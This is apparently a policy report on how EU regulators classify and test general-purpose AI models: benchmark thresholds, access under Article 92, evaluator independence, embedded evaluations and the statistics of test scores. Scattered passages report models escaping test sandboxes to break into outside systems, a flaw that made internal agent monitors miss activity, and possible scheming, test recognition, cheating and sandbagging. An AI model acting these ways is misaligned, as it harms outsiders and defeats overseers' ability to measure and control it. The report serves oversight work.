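A low threshold takes up more of the regulator's time. If 40 models were in the class, the AI Office's safety unit would have about one person per model, and those people also have tests to design. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the example model above and Llama 3.1 405B, which is probably right for both by now. But it would still leave out DeepSeek-V3 and its successors, and it would release some mid-sized models that might deserve attention. A higher threshold therefore makes sense only if the Commission can also bring in efficient models based on their test results. The Commission's priorities for 2026 were in the wrong order, because they put the threshold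 first and set aside the criteria that would make a higher one safe.

### Combining several scores into one

In one of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues outlined a possible way to classify models by their test results. They proposed six public benchmarks and demonstrated the approach with four of them on 33 models, using data from early 2025. The four were MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The other two test models as agents that write software or build machine-learning systems.

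Adding up the raw scores would give extra influence to whichever benchmark happens to spread the models out most. The researchers therefore put all four on a common scale first. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum which captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum can serve as a measure of general capability. To calculate it, a tester multiplies each result, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the products are:

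| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, which gives a combined score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used 0.99 as an illustrative cut-off, so any model with a higher score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

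They would test in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would get no further tests. The rest would need at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 to move on to the expensive agent tests. These percentages are illustrative too.

The ranking hardly changes when the researchers remove any one benchmark. The rank correlation with the original order stays between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the underlying data are sound. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest openly available models at the time, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears with 73.3% on the difficult mathematics questions, just ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. That score must be either an error or a missing value that the researchers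 filled in statistically. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and a regulator would have to be much more careful before relying on such a table in court.

The combined score also captures only 69% of the variation between models, and none of the four benchmarks tests hacking or biology. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for predicting performance on new tasks, argues that benchmark results in general are a weak basis for predicting how a model will do on tasks outside the test. A regulator would therefore still need cheap screening tests for each major risk alongside the combined score.

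### Where to put the cut-off

The study leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and attitude to risk. Nine of the 33 models qualify if the reference is GPT-4o, counting GPT-4o itself, but only two qualify if it is o1-preview.

Wherever the cut-off is, some model will be just below it. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 in the demonstration, against 0.99 for GPT-4o. Four more correct answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above the cut-off, a difference that can easily arise by chance. A gap of four answers is a weak reason to give one company extra legal duties and spare another.

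A regulator could reduce the problem by placing the cut-off in a gap between models' scores. The widest gap in the top half of the table is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34. A cut-off halfway between them would have put six models in the class, with no model within 0.2 of it. New models soon fill such gaps, but the regulator would at least avoid starting with a dispute over a model that narrowly missed the cut-off.

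The cut-off also has to rise as the most advanced models improve, and the European Commission confirms that it has no fixed level in mind. Hobbhahn and colleagues would raise the cut-off in their six-monthly updates, and they accept that older models would then leave the class.

Comparing models with the most advanced ones is the weakest part of the legal standard, because a model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out. A model that could give useful help with a biological weapon in 2025 still can in 2027, when it will probably be cheaper to run and more people may have copies. A relative standard makes sense for directing a small staff towards the frontier, where surprises are most likely, but it fails as a definition of danger. To keep some older models in the class, the Commission may need to use its power to designate models for their impact.

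### Effort and incentives

DeepSeek-R1's result shows how much a classification can depend on elicitation. Its score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have eliminated it at the first stage, and nobody would have run the remaining tests. The low score was an accident, but a company could produce one deliberately by tightly limiting the length of answers.

Companies have a motive to do so, because a lower score means fewer duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to hold companies back, since customers also look at these benchmarks and a low score would make the product seem bad. This argument is less convincing because a company doesn't have to give everyone the same score. It could advertise the score from its best set-up and send the AI Office the score from a plain one.

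The study handles exam-style benchmarks better, by prescribing the procedure. The model sees no worked examples, reasons step by step before it answers, and runs at a fixed setting for randomness. On three of the four benchmarks, the tester averages the results of three runs. If the regulator follows the method that the company says it used and gets a substantially higher score, the regulator's score counts. Agent tests are harder to standardise because the results depend heavily on the tools and software around the model. The study requires only basic tools, on the grounds that comparing models doesn't require the best performance from each. But some models may benefit more than others from better tools, so a basic set-up can rank them in the wrong order.

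According to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after it is on the market. An early low score should therefore be provisional. After the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is an exception, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be wrong. A large jump in performance with new tools ought to count as a substantial change.

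### How often a good test gets it wrong

Even an honest and fairly accurate test can mislead when few models truly qualify. Suppose that there are 50 general-purpose models, that 5 of them have high-impact capabilities, and that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both groups. On average, the results would be:

| | Test flags the model | Test doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models that qualify | 4.5 | 0.5 |
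| 45 models that don't | 4.5 | 40.5 |

If a test correctly flags 90% of the models that qualify for a legal classification, it may still wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. When nine times as many models don't qualify as do, half of the flagged models will be wrongly flagged, because the larger group produces as many flags as the smaller one.

Screening models by compute first can make the test's flags more reliable. If a compute threshold narrowed the 50 models to 15, including all 5 that qualify, the same test would on average flag 4.5 models correctly and 1 wrongly, so about 82% of its flags would be right. But if the threshold wrongly excludes an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, no later test can correct the mistake.

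Another option is to give the flagged models a second test. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90% of the models flagged twice would truly qualify. But errors often have a common cause. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on all four benchmarks in the demonstration, so a second test with the same set-up would have produced the same error. The second test should be a different kind, such as a cyber range or red-teaming by specialists.

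The two errors also have different consequences. A company whose model is wrongly flagged pays for unnecessary risk assessments, and the AI Office wastes time on it. If the test misses a model, its provider doesn't have to assess systemic risks at all. Missing a model is generally worse, so the regulator should set a fairly low cut-off and resolve companies' challenges quickly. A slow procedure would hurt small providers most, because they have to meet all the duties while they wait.

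### Model categories, modified models and reach

The outside experts at the Joint Research Centre also wrote reports on compute thresholds, on what counts as a general-purpose model, on modified models and on reach. For each of the last three, the regulator has to choose between a number that is easy to measure and a property that matters more.

For now, the Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also list the training compute of several small models, which doesn't always rise with model size. One with 3.8 billion parameters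 is below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while another with 600 million is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens. The Commission may use benchmarks for this decision in future.

Modified models are harder to classify. Many companies train somebody else's model further, and such a company becomes a provider in its own right if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model to their own documents. But somebody could strip the safeguards from an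 openly available model with a tiny fraction of that compute, and the result could be far more dangerous than the original.

The Joint Research Centre's report on modified models proposes a framework based on changes in behaviour, which fits this danger much better but would cost more, because somebody has to run the same tests on the original and the modified version. Small companies may not be able to do that, and the AI Office can't do it for every variant on the internet. The Office could keep the one-third rule for ordinary cases and test only modifications that deliberately remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill.

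Reach, the number of people who use a model, is the only criterion unrelated to the model's capabilities. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that a Joint Research Centre study treats reach as a key possible indicator and offers a framework for measuring and reporting it. A mediocre model with 100 million users could do more harm by misleading them than a highly capable model with a thousand users.

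Counting those people is difficult, though. A provider knows how many business customers it has, but may not know how many people use the products those customers build. If the model is free to download, nobody has a complete count. A low number may therefore only mean that the provider cannot see most of the use, although a high number is still good evidence of reach.

### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators use test scores quite differently. A company that offers generative AI to the public in China must carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launch if its service could influence public opinion. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets numerical pass marks for that assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, which range from undermining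 state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The pass marks are as follows:

| Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 questions from the main bank | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since carried this approach forward.

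A company can know before launch whether it will pass, and the same numbers apply to start-ups and large companies. The limit on refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. By contrast, a European provider that wants to show that its model is an exception cannot know in advance whether it will succeed, because no published score guarantees that the Commission will agree.

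Pass marks count every failure equally. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whether those answers are mildly rude or disastrous. It can also pass with a 95% refusal rate, answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, even if those 15 answers are usable instructions for making nerve agents. Companies can tune a model to the kinds of question in the test's question bank, and they have little reason to improve the model once it has passed.

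The Chinese pass marks couldn't replace the test in Article 51, because they measure how a finished service behaves. A very capable model with good filters would pass easily, even though the systemic-risk class is meant to include such models. Pass marks would suit the narrower task of checking whether a safeguard works after the AI Office has ordered a company to improve it. The office could set a separate mark for each type of harm and allow no failures on the most dangerous questions.

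Such marks would naturally belong in a European technical standard, but one is a long way off. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service noted that the European Commission hadn't yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

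## Getting access to a model and choosing who tests it

Anyone with a customer account can test a public model on exam questions and score the answers. A tester needs the company's consent or a legal order to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off, or how its maker used it before release. The AI Office can now obtain such an order, though most outside testing still happens with the company's consent.

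### The power to evaluate under Article 92

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The office can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model classified as having systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

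Neither ground mentions testing a model to decide whether it belongs in the class, and the second covers only models already in it. The AI Office would therefore probably have to rely on public tests and documents for an efficient model below the compute threshold until the Commission designated the model, unless the Office also suspected a breach of the Act. It could demand deeper access to look for systemic risks only after the designation.

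An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. This step is optional.
2. The office consults the AI Board. It needs the member states' views but not their consent.
3. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It must give the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons and a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.
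4. AI Office staff run the tests, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

The dialogue helps a small office ask for the right things. It also gives the provider notice, so the provider could tighten a filter before the testers arrive, though it can hardly change a model's abilities in a week.

The detailed rules are in an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access decision must specify the technical means and conditions, and it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These minimums matter because they affect how long a test takes. For example, a test with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts per task and two hours per attempt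 requires 20,000 hours of running time. That takes more than two years if the connection allows only one attempt at a time, but about four days if 200 attempts run in parallel.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record its tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This gives the AI Office a legal way to keep test questions secret, although it may struggle to verify that a company has stopped recording on its own servers.

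Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release as well as after. It isn't clear whether the AI Office has used Article 92 yet. Its reported enforcement steps since August are requests for information, which must come before an Article 92 evaluation if the evaluation is meant to check compliance.

### What each level of access reveals

The regulation lets the Commission request access to anything from an ordinary programming interface to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, but it must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. The AI Office would therefore struggle to justify demanding the weights just to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

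| Access | What a tester can establish | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product on sale behaves and whether its safeguards hold | The provider can see and keep the test questions |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters | Anyone who steals the login gets an unprotected model |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer | How the model reached its answer, and signs that it recognised the test | A leak could help competitors to copy the model |
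| Weights | What further training can bring out, and what happens inside the model | Nobody can take back stolen weights |
| Internal models, logs and systems | How the company uses and supervises its models before release | Exposure of trade secrets and of customers' data |

More access can keep testers from underestimating or overestimating a model's abilities. A tester who sees only a wrong answer may conclude that the model lacks an ability, when the reasoning trace would show that it solved the problem and then ran out of tokens. The trace can also reveal that a right answer came from a question the model had memorized from its training data.

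Of the items in the table, only the weights let the AI Office run a model on its own machines, where the provider can't see the test questions. The office would then need enough hardware to run a frontier model and enough security to stop hackers and intelligence services from stealing it. For most purposes, an interface to the version without safeguards is probably the better choice.

Internal logs are also valuable because they can contain rare events. Suppose a model tries to switch off its own monitoring in one run out of 10,000. A tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once. If the company's engineers have used the model a million times, their logs should contain about 100 cases.

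Some weaknesses are in the systems a company runs around its model, so benchmark scores for the model don't reveal them. In a pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

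Deeper access is often safer on the company's premises than over the internet. A remote tester needs login credentials, and stolen credentials may stay valid for months. On site, the company can supply the computers, log what testers do and check what they take home. The AI Office might prefer this arrangement for the most sensitive material, but testers who work on the company's computers can't keep their questions as secret.

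### Experts appointed by the Commission

The Commission can find independent experts for an evaluation in three ways. It can publish a call and keep a standing list of those who qualify, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through a public tender. The contractors from the AI Office's €9.08 million tender could presumably serve as experts under the third option.

The Commission must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources when it judges whether an expert is independent. It must also consider contracts with any provider, not just the one under examination, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. The Commission can therefore appoint a specialist whom a strict ban would rule out, but the provider may dispute how it weighed the factors. The Future of Life Institute (2026) asked for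 stronger criteria on both independence and competence when the regulation was still a draft.

A provider can object to the experts the Commission appoints to test its model. An objection about independence or expertise can lead to an expert's dismissal only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, and even then the Commission can choose to keep the expert. This high standard makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. A provider with a reasonable but unproven objection would have to wait to raise it until it contests the result.

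### Evaluators hired by the provider

Most external evaluators work for the provider rather than the Commission. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A provider is exempt from this requirement if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

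The second exception depends on what "adequately qualified" means. If the standard is vague, a company can hire a friendly consultancy with little experience. If it is very strict, hardly any organisation meets it, and companies can truthfully report that they found nobody qualified.

The AI Office presented a proposal for the standard at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 organisations took part, and the AI Office published its report on 21 October. The office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field of the risk, such as virology, and have the skills to evaluate models. They should also be free of the provider's influence over their management, finances and operations.

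According to the European Commission, participants mostly liked the proposal but had concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in the written report, which it describes as its current view and subject to change. Companies have been required to have their models' risks assessed since August 2025, so they have spent more than a year choosing evaluators without an official standard.

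Adding the two sets of scores together would be a mistake. An evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence would get the same total as one with 6 for each, although the first may be unable to criticise its client. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would avoid this.

These requirements are separate from those for the Commission's own experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop explicitly excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission appoints under the AI Act. An organisation could therefore be independent enough for a provider to hire but not for the Commission to appoint. This difference makes some sense, because the Commission may have to defend its expert's findings in court.

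The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated, used to consult for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. It requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is also lenient about ties through family and friends.

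A longer questionnaire would easily close most of these gaps, but Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get another invitation, and no declaration of interests can change that as long as the company picks its own evaluators. The AI Office's scores wouldn't solve this either, since a provider could still choose the most lenient evaluator that passes. The office could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each risk and assign one at random, or at least ask a provider to explain why it changed evaluators after a critical report.

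### Embedded evaluations

Until recently, external evaluators usually tested a model's final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. For example, a model could sabotage the training of its successor months before any customer used either. The Hugging Face incident also began during internal testing.

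In an embedded evaluation, external evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long worked on site in a similar way. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop on the subject, to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists quite basic questions, such as which documents evaluators should see, how long they should stay, when a company may delay publication and who could grade the evaluators.

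There is little experience to draw on so far. Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases, both in 2026:

- In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several unknown weaknesses.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

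Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a third, larger project in November, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, roughly 35 times as much working time as METR spent at Anthropic. The Apollo team will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms during training, in evaluations and in internal use.

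The AI Office couldn't do this on its own, because placing a team of six at each of the six large Code of Practice signatories listed earlier would take 36 people, as many as its entire safety unit had in July. Its legal powers are less of an obstacle, because the implementing regulation already allows the same level of access that the provider's employees have. The office could use embedded evaluators' reports to decide where to look, and save Article 92 for cases where a company has refused the evaluators something important.

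### Where the proposals differ

The AI Office's call refers to ideas from the AI Evaluator Forum, Apollo and GovAI (the research institute behind the paper by Charnock and colleagues). All three want deep access and public reports, and they disagree mainly about the details.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the most access. It says evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other outsiders, and should be able to speak to staff one to one. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have the same access as comparable employees, and they want companies to give reasons whenever they refuse a request. But they suggest escorts and supervision to protect trade secrets, and an engineer is less likely to admit that a safety check doesn't work if a company escort is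 present.

Apollo starts from the company's claims about safety and asks what evidence would confirm or refute each one. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

1. training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
2. strong tests found no tendency to do so;
3. the model never attempted it during internal use;
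4. somebody would notice if the model's reasoning turned to subversion.

An evaluator needs the training data and reward signals for the first claim, and the usage logs for the third. A regulator could easily adapt this method because it ties each request for access to a specific question, as Article 92 requires. Its weakness is that evaluators may find only the problems the list anticipates. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be free to investigate unexpected findings as well.

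All three proposals favour publication. The forum would let companies redact reports for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every three months, with a note on whether any redaction affects the conclusions. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause would defeat the purpose of publication, since a company is most likely to use it when the findings are bad. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that the company withdrew. Apollo has a similar right under its agreement with OpenAI, which lets it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

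The forum's conditions on independence are the most specific. A company must not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it or make payment depend on the findings. The forum also wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses more on influence, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on a company's decisions.

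Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before an evaluator may join one of the company's competitors. This protects the company's secrets but doesn't address evaluators who hope for a job at the company itself. A rule they cite from American banking is a better model for that problem. It bars certain senior examiners for a year from accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. The AI Office should ask for both waiting periods.

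The people behind these proposals are a fairly small group. The signatories of the forum's letter, who signed in a personal capacity, include senior people at FAR.AI, SaferAI, SecureBio and GovAI, all of which are working on the AI Office's contract for biological and chemical risks. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network of evaluators that share staff, board members and donors with each other and, in some cases, with the AI industry. The chief executive of one of them, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't make the proposals wrong. Many of the conditions would cost evaluators business, and the letter's signatories also include academics such as Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell. But the AI Office will be asking people who hope to evaluate models how it should regulate evaluators, so it would be wise to invite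 auditors from banking or nuclear safety as well.

Every embedded evaluation also makes it harder for the Commission to find experts. After four months inside OpenAI, Apollo will have a recent contract with a provider, and the Commission must take that into account if it wants to appoint Apollo to test any company's model within the next year. The companies could unintentionally hire most of the best evaluators before the regulator needs them.

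### What the companies have agreed to

Providers used to be more cautious about outside testing. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), described third-party assessments as a complement to companies' own assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI's safety framework promised to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible".

By September 2026, after the summer's incidents, chief executives of AI companies were competing to sound more open. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give them employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

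On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators won't have employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Apollo describes the terms as "scoped rules of access", which supports Mowshowitz's reading.

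Companies have real reasons to be cautious about on-site evaluators, who may overhear things unrelated to their work and whose written records a court can demand. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded evaluations are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on these risks while a more secretive rival avoids them. This is a good argument for making embedded evaluations compulsory, at least for the few companies at the frontier. Illinois has taken a step in that direction by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although an annual compliance audit is much less extensive than an embedded evaluation.

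### When a test harms outsiders

A test of a model's hacking ability can turn into a real attack if the model reaches the internet. Besides the Hugging Face case, Charnock and colleagues list three incidents at Anthropic where models in cybersecurity tests got online through badly configured test environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models reportedly compromised another company's systems in a similar way. The companies had not meant to let these models out, and Anthropic didn't notice at first that its models had got out.

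The safest precaution is to disconnect the model from the internet and give it copies of whatever it needs. This makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers look things up and download tools. A read-only connection would be a reasonable compromise for many tasks, because it would let the model consult documentation but make it much harder for it to break into anyone's systems. Where a test needs a live connection, a person should approve anything the model sends out, and somebody should have the authority to stop the run at once.

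The AI Office will face this problem as soon as it tests hacking ability under Article 92, because the most informative version of a model is the one without safeguards. The implementing regulation requires experts to protect confidential information but has no rules for protecting people outside the test. The office's power to switch off the provider's logging could add to the danger, since the first sign that a model had escaped might be in those logs. If the office uses that power, it should keep its own complete record and have someone monitor it during the test. It should also settle in advance who will warn any victims and who will pay for any damage.

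## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

Once testers have a score, the AI Office has to decide how far to rely on it. A score can be misleading because of chance, because the testers made too little effort, or because the model cheated or behaved differently under test. The checks below run roughly from the quickest, which takes a few minutes with a calculator, to the slowest, which needs a second team.

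| Check | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | The score has no margin of error, or the margin includes the threshold |
| Elicitation | The score is still rising as testers add attempts, time or tools |
| Cheating | The log shows the model searching for answers or probing the scoring software |
| Recognition of the test | The model behaves differently when testers tell it that it is in a test |
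| Underperformance | The model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind |
| Replication | A second team with the same tasks and settings gets a clearly different score |

None of these checks helps if the test measures the wrong thing.

### Sampling error

Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error of the 62% is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38)/200, or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 55% to 69%. Because this interval includes 60%, the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

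In a one-sided 95% test, a model passes only if a model with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score that well less than 5% of the time. With 200 tasks, the model would have to solve at least 132 to pass. For a score of 62% to be enough, the test would need about 1,600 tasks. Even then, a model with a true rate of 62% would pass only about half the time, because its score would fall below 62% about as often as above it. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 3,700 tasks. A regulator that can run only 200 tasks shouldn't write a rule that depends on the difference between 60% and 62%.

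Running the same 200 tasks eight times would produce 1,600 results, but it wouldn't average out the luck of which tasks the testers happened to write.

The simple formula also holds only if the tasks are unrelated. If the 200 tasks are 40 groups of five variations, a model that solves one task in a group will probably solve the others. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises to 5.9 points and the interval widens to about 50% to 74%. The 200 tasks then give about as much precision as 67 unrelated ones.

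Many testers overlook this. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they allow for grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the first interval above, the real margin would be 11 to 17 points either way instead of 7.

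The correlation can also be much lower than 0.5, so testers should measure it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, the standard error of a model's average score would be only about 26% larger than the simple formula gives.

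When testers compare two models, as the AI Office must do for classification, they can get a more precise result from a small test by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Say model A solves 124 of the 200 tasks and model B solves 112. If each model had taken a different test, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 4.9 points and could easily be chance. But if they took the same test, and had the same result on 180 tasks while A alone solved 16 and B alone solved 4, the standard error is only 2.2 points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

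### The best attempt or every attempt

A 10% success rate per attempt, as in the earlier flag-capturing example, gives an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. The right figure for the regulator depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and whether the user can recognise a success.

For hacking, the 88% is usually the better measure of danger, because a program can keep trying and can easily check whether a stolen password works. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the best measure is somewhere between the 88% and the success rate on a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is closer to what matters when someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon, because twenty answers are of limited use to a person who can't tell which one is right and needs weeks and scarce materials to try each of them.

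The regulator should ask how often safeguards withstand a whole series of attacks, because an attacker needs only one success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attack gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

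Reliability also matters when people depend on a model for ordinary work. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues at Google ran each question six times on 18 models. They then calculated how often a model would succeed at least once in four attempts, and how often it would succeed in all four. If a model answers correctly in five of the six runs, every possible set of four runs includes a success, but only a third of those sets contain no failure. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all.

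| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | At least one of 16 in a family | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Opus is 6.6 points behind Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind when every attempt has to succeed. A regulator that looked only at the best attempts would hardly see a difference between the three models.

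But the low figures don't show that these models are less reliable than people. People answered the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time. Someone with that accuracy, whose mistakes were independent, would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

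The table also shows why testers shouldn't assume that attempts are independent. If GPT-6 Luna had a 74.8% chance on every attempt at every question, it would succeed at least once in four attempts 99.6% of the time. The real figure is 85.4%, because the model gets some questions wrong every time. Similarly, a model that averages 10% on a hacking benchmark might always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest, in which case 20 attempts would be no better than one.

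A few runs are also a poor basis for predicting the results of many runs. After one success in ten runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 0.3% to 45%. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could therefore be anything from 5% to almost 100%. If repeated attempts matter, testers should run them instead of extrapolating.

The amount of reasoning a model does in each attempt can also affect its score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 67.6% of families at its highest effort setting, but for 35.3% when given less time to reason. Gemini 4 Neon's results were almost the same at its lowest and highest settings. A score that has stopped rising with more effort is better evidence of a model's limit than one that is still rising when the testing budget runs out.

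### Cheating

A model cheats when it gets a result by breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a flaw in the test. Unlike too little effort, successful cheating makes a capability score too high.

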